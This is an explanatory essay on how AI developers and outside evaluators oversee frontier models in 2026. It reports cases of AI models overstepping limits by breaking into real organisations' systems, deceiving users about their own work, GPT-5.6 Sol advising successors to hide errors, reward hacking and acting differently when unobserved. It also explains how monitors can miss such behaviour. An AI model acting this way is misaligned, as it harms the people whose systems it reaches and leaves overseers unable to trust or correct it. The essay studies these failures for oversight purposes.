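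A *system card* describes a model's abilities, test results and known faults. Companies usually publish it with the model, so outsiders read it too late to object to the release. Staff may still test more carefully if they know the results will be public. David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and wrote in October that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". He blamed OpenAI's culture and its rush from launch to launch more than any missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*.

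Release checks also miss models that stay inside the company. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic disclosed a model it had no plans to release, which was more capable than Claude Mythos 5, then one of its strongest. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, covers internal models only in some cases. For its Astra model, OpenAI added a compulsory alignment test before employees could use it more widely.

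### How Claude models reached real organisations

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real computer systems without permission during security exercises. Like the reinforced cockpit door, the exercises were a safeguard that created a new danger. An outside partner had built them, and the models had to find a hidden piece of information on a target machine. Anthropic had left off the filters that normally block hacking so that it could measure the models' full abilities. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open.

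In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of protection, the set-up of the test environment. That spring it had begun a major security effort and moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, but the effort did not cover evaluations, especially those run by partners. The company monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but its automated reviews usually covered only a sample of the records and ran after the tests had finished.

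Anthropic discovered the three incidents after OpenAI's disclosure of a similar failure prompted it to search its own records, beginning two days later on 23 July. In a letter, Rep. Casar's office notes that the earliest incident had gone undetected for about three months, and argues that nothing suggests Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

The search covered about 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model did and wrote, but it missed a fourth incident, from January. Staff found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR to examine. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. People could not have read all the flagged transcripts, but using Claude as the reviewer risks a common-cause failure, because it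 may share the blind spots of the models it is checking.

Anthropic's changes address several specific weaknesses.

| Weakness | Change |
|---|---|
| Someone left an internet connection open | Partners should provide no internet access by default and verify this before every evaluation |
| The instructions did not say which systems were off limits | Every set of instructions should state the targets and boundaries |
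| A model may look elsewhere if it cannot solve the exercise as intended | Partners should confirm that each exercise has a solution |
| Automated reviews usually covered only a sample of transcripts, after the tests | A monitor should watch each run, stop it if the model goes out of bounds and alert a person |

This is in effect a pre-flight checklist, and someone can verify the answers to most of its items. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to it. Spot checks would show whether these organisations follow the checklist or only mark its items as done.

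The company also paused some of its own work. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic was the second of the leading AI developers to reveal such a pause, after OpenAI. Anthropic stopped security evaluations of unreleased models, and for several weeks it halted the riskier parts of *reinforcement learning*, training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. By 31 August the evaluations and most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk training tasks remained paused until they had a manual review or a better monitor. In November Anthropic announced a separate delay to the training of its next model.

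Some of Anthropic's earlier checks had worked. In February staff noticed that a model in training was learning to exploit its reward system, and discarded three days of training. In April the company froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. But Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated system as false alarms, much as clinicians override drug alerts.

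To see what such faulty tasks can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 tasks that models had cheated on or could have. In simulations, this model would cause serious harm to score well. The same model before this training and several of the company's public models misbehaved less. The result supports Anthropic's suspicion that flawed training tasks contributed to the real incidents, but it does not show how much they contributed.

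### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved model

OpenAI's first pause of the summer followed a routine check of a new model designed to work alone for long periods. The small group of employees using the model and the company's monitoring found it acting outside its instructions in ways that earlier tests had missed. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes how the company withdrew access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring and restored limited access.

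The most serious incident came to light outside OpenAI. In July a group of the company's agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a security evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI then suspended research runs in which its strongest models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and let them resume case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning on models intended for release, for two weeks. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*.

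OpenAI had mainly monitored internal use and its largest training runs, and had not covered every run that used tools. The company extended its monitoring and now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false. This is a sensible default because a busy team can stop a run without first proving that something is wrong.

In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the new system's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and had teams of agents try to break out of the research environment. The agents found previously unknown flaws,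 which the company fixed. Training restarted on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in a separate decision. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI planned to train the same underlying model further, and in November it was still citing GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it had held back.

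This is good evidence that tests before release can stop a product, but weaker evidence that they would stop a profitable one, since customers would not want a model that misreports its own work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business.

| Problem | How it came to light | Was the pause over? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model exceeds its instructions | Routine monitoring | Yes, for limited internal use, by 20 July |
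| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | The victim's disclosure | Largely, by 28 August |
| Claude models reach real organisations | A rival's disclosure, then a special search | Mostly, by 31 August |
| Claude Mythos 5 acts without permission in a British government test | The outside tester's report | Mostly, by 31 August |
| Astra may be dangerously good at cyberattacks | Tests against a threshold set in advance | Yes, OpenAI released Astra in September |
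| An OpenAI research model reaches the internet | Routine monitoring | Yes, on 1 October |
| GPT-6.1 Astra deceives users and exceeds its authority | Tests before release | No, the model was still unreleased in November |

The companies learnt from outsiders about the break-ins at real organisations. Routine checks worked better in September, after OpenAI extended them. Rules set in advance mattered mainly for Astra, because the thresholds in safety frameworks concern what a model can do, while most of the year's other problems concerned what models did and whether testers had sealed the test environment.

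### Safety cases before training

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use them to justify developing or releasing a system.

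Under a capability threshold, work continues unless a test shows danger, while under a safety case it waits until someone has made a convincing argument for going on. Requiring a safety case would help with what Anthropic called the "zone of ambiguity", where tests could show neither that a model was dangerous nor that it was safe. It would also make weak tests a reason for delay.

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The company called full safety cases an aspiration, since each more capable model brings behaviour that is hard to predict. Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, sets out the procedure:

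1. The training team explains how it will train the model to behave, contain it and monitor it.
2. A member of another team writes a dissenting report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head of safety, the chief scientist and a head or vice-president of research, and any one of them can veto the run.
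4. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.
5. If a new problem could undermine the argument, the company activates a plan to pause all the affected runs.

Individual vetoes catch more dangers than a majority vote would but raise more false alarms, as with two checkers who can each stop a case. The automatic pause improves on August's rule, which left staff to act. The senior leader in charge of a run would also answer for its safety case in performance reviews, so a careless argument could damage their career.

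The dissenting report is the best of the five ideas, but the dissenter starts from the training team's argument, so the check is closer to primed than independent. OpenAI could ask the dissenter to list the main dangers before reading that argument. All the reviewers also work for a company that loses money when training stops, which weakens their review.

thezvi, who often criticises AI companies, thought the plan might not be enough but would be far better than current practice if OpenAI carried out all of it. In September the company was still putting it into effect, and by November it listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced. The best sign that reviewers are using their power would be a record of runs they had vetoed or changed, like a surgical team's record of good catches.

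### Reporting a problem from inside

Staff may know about a weakness before any monitor detects its effects. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible to keep the releases on time. This account comes from a *New York Times* article based on the emails and the employees' statements, which DT Next carried under the title *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. An OpenAI spokesman said the company takes all such concerns seriously.

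On this account, the employees noticed the danger and spoke up, unlike the first officers at Burbank and Little Rock. The warning failed because it reached people who were trying to meet a deadline. A reporting channel therefore needs to lead to someone who can act on a warning and is not responsible for meeting the release date.

Anthropic has a formal channel for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In version 2.2 of that policy, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to notify the Responsible Scaling Officer, protection from retaliation and a route to the board for complaints about the officer. In March 2026 it published an updated reporting policy that adds channels and lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach. The informal route could be especially useful, because hospital staff often fail to report harm that they don't recognise as reportable.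 But the policy covers breaches of Anthropic's own rules, so an employee worried about a partner's poorly monitored tests might not have found a breach to report.

OpenAI's newest procedure covers misconduct by models. Since 16 September 2026, any employee has been able to flag a suspected case, and senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether to investigate, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. The company promises to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. More complex cases can take longer. The deadlines could make disclosure much faster, since the six incidents OpenAI disclosed with the procedure date back as far as October 2025. But outsiders cannot easily check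 whether OpenAI meets the deadlines, because they do not know when an employee first raised a case.

California's SB 53 requires all large developers, including Google and Meta, to give staff who handle catastrophic risks an anonymous internal reporting channel and to send monthly updates to those who use it. The updates address one of the main failings of hospital reporting, where staff often never heard what became of a report.

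All these channels lead back to the employer, unlike the NASA system for pilots. Trust at OpenAI may have suffered in October, when the company dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had mishandled sensitive information, which they dispute, according to Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In November, California sued the company, alleging that its culture put growth and speed above safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

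### Why Anthropic asks Claude to accept oversight

The models also need checking. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets the goal that they consistently follow the company's constitution, which describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight during the current period of AI development, even when Claude is confident in its own judgement.

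The reason is that training is imperfect. A model could come out of it with harmful values or mistaken beliefs and be unaware of them, so people need to be able to notice and correct the fault. If *p* is the chance that the model's values are sound, supporting oversight is worthwhile when

(1 − p) × harm prevented > p × benefit lost.

Suppose the probability *p* that the values are sound is 95%, and that oversight reduces the benefit by 1 unit when they are sound and prevents 100 units of harm when they are not. On average, oversight then reduces the benefit by 0.95 units and prevents 5 units of harm.

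One objection is that a model with good values will sometimes have to accept a bad correction. The constitution accepts this drawback but tries to limit it by letting Claude disagree openly and refuse to take part in something it finds wrong, though Claude should not lie, sabotage the work or try to escape control. A second objection is that the overseers may be at fault. If Claude has strong evidence that those directing it have no legitimate authority or are committing extreme misconduct, the constitution lets it withdraw its help, but not deceive or resist them.

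The argument influences only a model that has absorbed it, and training that fails to instil good values may also fail to instil support for oversight. The constitution is therefore a soft commitment, and the company still needs checks that work without the model's cooperation.

### Why a model's word is weak evidence

Asking a model whether it endorses the rules reveals little, because developers train models to give acceptable answers. Suppose that 95% of models have sound values, and that 99% of models say they support oversight, whether or not their values are sound. An evaluator who gets this answer from a model should still put the chance that its values are sound at 95%. The answer would be evidence of sound values only if models with bad values were less likely to give it.

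Anthropic made a related mistake about the July incidents. It first described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written in their reasoning that the systems they were attacking were part of a simulation. After a longer investigation, Anthropic withdrew that interpretation and said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models wrote.

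The investigators reran the models from points in the original transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. When the evidence made it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged the possible harm more often but carried on much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model that saw individual pieces of evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Mythos 5 was more likely to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

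Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. It resembles how people talk themselves into an exception when tempted, though the cause may differ. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. In reruns, it attacked much less often when given signs that it lacked permission. An internal research model stopped once it realised that the systems were real, but it carried on in most reruns, so its restraint may have been luck.

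The tests before release had shown no sign of misbehaviour this serious. Anthropic has since built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, in which that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, but only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated. Their rates are therefore a poor guide to how often they would cause real harm.

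### Monitoring sequences of actions

Many controls on AI assistants examine one action at a time and either block it or ask the user for approval. In a long task, each step can look acceptable even though the sequence leads to something the user would not have approved. In July 2026 OpenAI described a monitor it had built to review the entire sequence for signs that a model is evading a user's instruction or a safety limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

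Models sometimes seem to depart from their instructions simply because they forget them. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and that training them to remember kept their behaviour consistent with the instructions for longer. In people, this would be a memory lapse, and a remedy aimed at memory makes sense. A monitor is more useful when the model remembers the instruction and works around it.

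OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged those they missed to be minor. The test was small, and OpenAI chose the cases and graded the results. Leaving the decision to the user is also a weakness, because the user wants the task finished and may start dismissing alerts if many are false. Review is more independent for the training-run alerts introduced in August, which go to safety and security staff as well as researchers.

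A monitor that trusts the model's own explanation is primed to reach the same conclusion as the model. When Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the July incidents, the live monitors that block actions reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But a monitor that reviewed the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it accepted the model's view that the setting was simulated. Written reasoning still helps monitors catch a model that writes down a plan to cheat. But if developers reward or penalise that reasoning during training, the model may learn to hide its plans. Anthropic discovered in the spring that it had accidentally trained on the reasoning in a fraction of its runs, and it has since added technical protections.

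Even a reliable monitor catches nothing in activity it does not cover. Roughly,

share of problems caught = share of activity covered × share the monitor detects.

A monitor that detects 90% of the problems in the activity it covers, but covers only 60% of activity, catches about 54% of all problems, and fewer if the uncovered activity is riskier. Gaps in coverage can last for months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on conversations with its contractors from May 2025 until April 2026. By November 2026 OpenAI was monitoring all internal use of its frontier models with tools. In a pilot review earlier that year, METR and the research group Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have left hundreds of an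 agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two groups had not verified the fixes.

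## Outside evaluators and auditors

Unlike the staff who run a company's internal checks, an outside auditor does not answer to the company's managers. But the company often chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports bad news may lose a client.

Suppose an auditor earns $10,000 a year from a factory and will keep the contract for another five years only if the factory passes. A false pass is then worth $50,000 to the auditor. If only one false report in 100 is discovered, the penalty has to exceed $5 million to make lying unprofitable. Many auditors would refuse to lie anyway, but factories can switch auditors, so strict auditors lose work to lenient ones.

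### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to have a yearly outside audit. The factories chose and paid the auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system on about half of 473 plants.

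The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditors a flat fee from a central fund. Engineers from independent institutions then repeated the measurements at some of the plants. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the dust and soot in chimney smoke, but re-checks found that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, which suggests that the incentives made the difference, not the auditors' character.

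The plants in the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which the regulator was most likely to punish. Honest audits probably helped because the regulator acted on them. Since the researchers changed several things at once, the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

AI companies could copy the random assignment and the central fund. Re-checking would be harder than having a second engineer measure the same chimney, because no instrument measures how dangerous a model is. An outsider could still repeat a particular test or recount the answers to a staff survey.

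### Boeing's delegated certification

Before the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, some of the people checking the aircraft for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) were Boeing employees. The FAA has too few specialists to examine every part of a new airliner, so it delegates much of the work. From 2009, Boeing selected, paid and managed the employees who acted on the FAA's behalf.

The 737 MAX had a new automatic system, MCAS, that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

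A US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator in 2012, and considered the result catastrophic. Four Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they had perceived undue pressure.

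Delegation was only part of the problem. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA's own staff about MCAS, though a jury later acquitted one of them. Government inspectors can be deceived, but they have less to fear from reporting a problem than people whose careers depend on the manufacturer. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the people manufacturers appoint to do delegated work, and made it illegal for managers to interfere with that work.

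### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, after models from Anthropic and OpenAI had broken into real organisations' systems, Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier AI company give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both its training process and its finished products. Amodei committed Anthropic to this without waiting for its rivals. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI's evaluators would also have "employee-like access", according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026).

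On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls, a board committee and independent outside auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. The signatories also promised less than Amodei had asked for, because a company can hire an auditor without giving that auditor access close to an employee's.

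Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why access matters. Outsiders used to test mainly the final version of a model, shortly before its release. By then a model used inside the company may already have done harm, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. Testing a model also does not reveal the many risks that depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. Finally, a model may recognise a test and behave better during it, as hospital staff clean their hands more often in front of an auditor.

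### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from the nonprofit METR had begun work inside the company. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
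| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which evaluators can publicly challenge |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 |

METR is in the third tier, and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the first. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access afterwards. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will test models and their safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. Faculty's arrangement is also at an early stage.

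METR negotiated its terms. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish, but that Anthropic had become more open as the talks went on. On 14 October, the day before the announcement, METR publicly asked AI developers to let evaluators interview staff privately, publish promptly and be open about any limits on their work.

Anthropic does not let METR's embedded team see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of its models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, though it generally tries to share architectural details when they matter enough. METR reduces the risk of leaks by keeping the team's work secret even from colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

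### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI announced its agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The table's sources are ITPro and a blog post, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Evaluator | Task |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| Goodfire | Study the internal workings of models to help OpenAI monitor and correct training |
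| METR | Look for misconduct in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; test its monitors, under a preliminary agreement |
| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment |

Within the chosen training run, METR decides what to investigate and can run its own experiments. Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's, as Mowshowitz observes, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some.

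Apollo's pilot has the most detailed terms. They appear in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and in UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch article. The next table compares them with METR's terms at Anthropic.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Length | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months |
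| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessors, with the exceptions above | Code, data, training results and model versions relevant to agreed questions, models and periods |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | OpenAI selects the staff, and Apollo can suggest others |
| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for a finding, but not merely because it is unfavourable |
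| Publication | Anthropic has no veto, and METR can publicly question redactions | Two reports, in which Apollo can explain how redactions and limits on access affect its conclusions |

Apollo can publish what OpenAI's employees tell it in conversation only if the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but an employee's account of a failure with no written record may never be published.

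### Is this employee-like access?

Critics argue that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

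OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, said the evaluators would have "deep access" to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. They can also ask to speak to people who are not on the list. OpenAI says the agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord. This is plausible, but Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge. He still welcomed the agreements and the choice of evaluators.

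The critics are right that the pilot falls short of the access Altman promised. Employees learn a great deal that nobody thought to ask about, for example by overhearing complaints or seeing a worried message in a shared channel. An evaluator studying one training run might never hear of a warning like the one two OpenAI employees reportedly emailed to executives before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI could fairly answer that four months is too short to examine everything, and that the agreements still give outsiders more access than they had before. The pilot would then be a reasonable first step, provided the company does not describe it as fulfilling Altman's promise.

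### Apollo's four claims

Apollo organises its work around four claims about *subversion*, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the measures that keep it or its successors aligned and under control. OpenAI saw something similar during training, when its model GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions that advised future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. The right-hand column gives examples of what could count against each claim.

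| Claim | Possible evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Training did not give models a reason to subvert controls | Models earned higher rewards when they evaded a restriction |
| Demanding tests do not provoke subversion | A model disables a monitor during a test |
| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | Records of an employee's session show an attempt |
| Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion | A model evades a control without leaving any sign in its written reasoning |

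Apollo will publish one report on the training claim and another on the rest. Starting from a claim commits the company to something that evidence could refute, lets the evaluator ask for specific records, and lets readers see which claims the evaluator could not assess. A general request to "assess safety" would make it easier for either side to overlook an awkward subject.

However, the claims depend on one another. A search that finds no subversion during internal use is much less reassuring if models can hide their reasoning or if part of that use went unrecorded. Apollo's conclusion about detection will therefore affect how much weight its other findings deserve.

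A claim-based review also leaves out whatever the claims do not cover. An evaluator could confirm all four claims and learn nothing about whether thieves could steal the model or whether managers ignore warnings. Companies could offset this by letting evaluators spend part of their time on questions they choose themselves.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's earlier work for Anthropic gives some idea of what outside reviewers can achieve. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that two Claude models posed a very low risk of sabotage. Anthropic gave the reviewers redacted and unredacted drafts, but they had to take many of the company's answers on trust.

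METR (2026) reviewed the original 11 February version of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and a revised version that Anthropic sent it on 3 March. It published both reviews and recommended the review of the original version. Publishing both is good practice because otherwise a company could correct its mistakes before publication without readers learning how careful its first attempt was.

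The most critical review concerned Anthropic's February Risk Report, which argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. In May METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The company had relied partly on a small staff survey with coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

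A review that recorded only whether METR agreed with Anthropic would have missed all this. An outsider with modest access can also catch errors like the one in the survey, as long as the company shares the raw answers.

Two further studies followed on 5 November. One was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which was separate from the embedded team's work. Anthropic supplied internal data over about 11 weeks and let METR interview staff. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence it considered most informative, but METR could share its main conclusions and listed what it could and could not discuss.

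Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and now its Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially valuable and could show others how to speed up too, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His reason is serious, but a company could give the same reason for hiding something embarrassing. Readers who cannot see the evidence have to rely on METR's judgement and its honesty about what is missing.

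METR's companion study, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), shows what access can add. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the public version of Anthropic's August report stated that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, the central estimate was just below two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. One indicator was 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was not false, but only someone who had read both versions could see how much uncertainty it left out.

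### Money and independence

Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, according to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess.

An auditor has more to gain from a false pass if it also sells consulting to the company it audits. In the earlier example, losing the audit cost the auditor $50,000. If the auditor also earned $50,000 from consulting for the factory, the reward for a false pass would double. Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. In 2000, it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. After the collapse, Congress passed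 a law in 2002 that banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity in the field. That money could train many evaluators, but it would also make more of them dependent on the industry. A central fund that assigned evaluators to companies, as in Gujarat, would reduce this dependence.

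METR is more independent. It is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, though AI companies give it free use of their models for evaluations, research and engineering. Apollo Research excludes staff with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. Goodfire is less independent of OpenAI, which reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned OpenAI down.

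Evaluators can have social as well as financial ties to AI companies. Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, it is too small, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at will. METR discloses such ties and has worked from a research centre that also hosts people from AI companies. Gyges wrote this in September, before Anthropic gave METR the right to publish without the company's approval. That right partly answers the criticism, since METR could now embarrass Anthropic by describing what had gone wrong. But METR still cannot make Anthropic stop anything, and Anthropic can still end the arrangement.

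This is the main weakness in Anthropic's comparison with banking, where regulators place examiners inside large banks. A bank cannot choose its examiners or send them away, and the regulator can punish the bank. Even so, examiners can become less independent when they work closely with a bank. A 2009 study commissioned by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had often been too deferential to the banks. Rotating evaluators between companies would reduce this danger, though new evaluators take time to learn how a company works.

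### OpenAI's dismissals and what staff will say

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, alleging that they had mishandled sensitive information. The researchers dispute the allegation, and later said they worried that OpenAI was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators.

One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. After the November announcement, he wrote that embedded auditing works only if auditors get the same access as employees, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". He called Altman's September pledge an overpromise that the company wanted to walk back quietly.

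The public evidence does not show which account of the dismissals is right. A company must be able to act against people who leak its secrets, and embedded evaluators give it more secrets to protect. But the dismissals may discourage others from speaking even if OpenAI's account is correct. An employee who wants to warn an evaluator about a badly monitored test may be unable to tell whether the warning would reveal confidential information, so it is safer to keep quiet.

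OpenAI's rules for Apollo add to the difficulty because if Apollo has to ask the company to confirm what someone said, and only a few employees knew about the matter, managers may guess who spoke. An evaluator could do for these employees what NASA's reporting system does for pilots only if the employees could contact it without their employer finding out.

A company could fix much of this by promising in writing not to discipline anyone for telling an evaluator about a safety problem, with narrow exceptions such as passwords or customers' data. Evaluators could interview staff privately, as METR has proposed, and publish how many people they spoke to. Current law offers little protection. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to suitable people inside the company, but it does not cover talking to a private evaluator.

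### What the law requires

Voluntary arrangements last only as long as the company wants them to. Laws can make audits compulsory, though the main measures differ widely.

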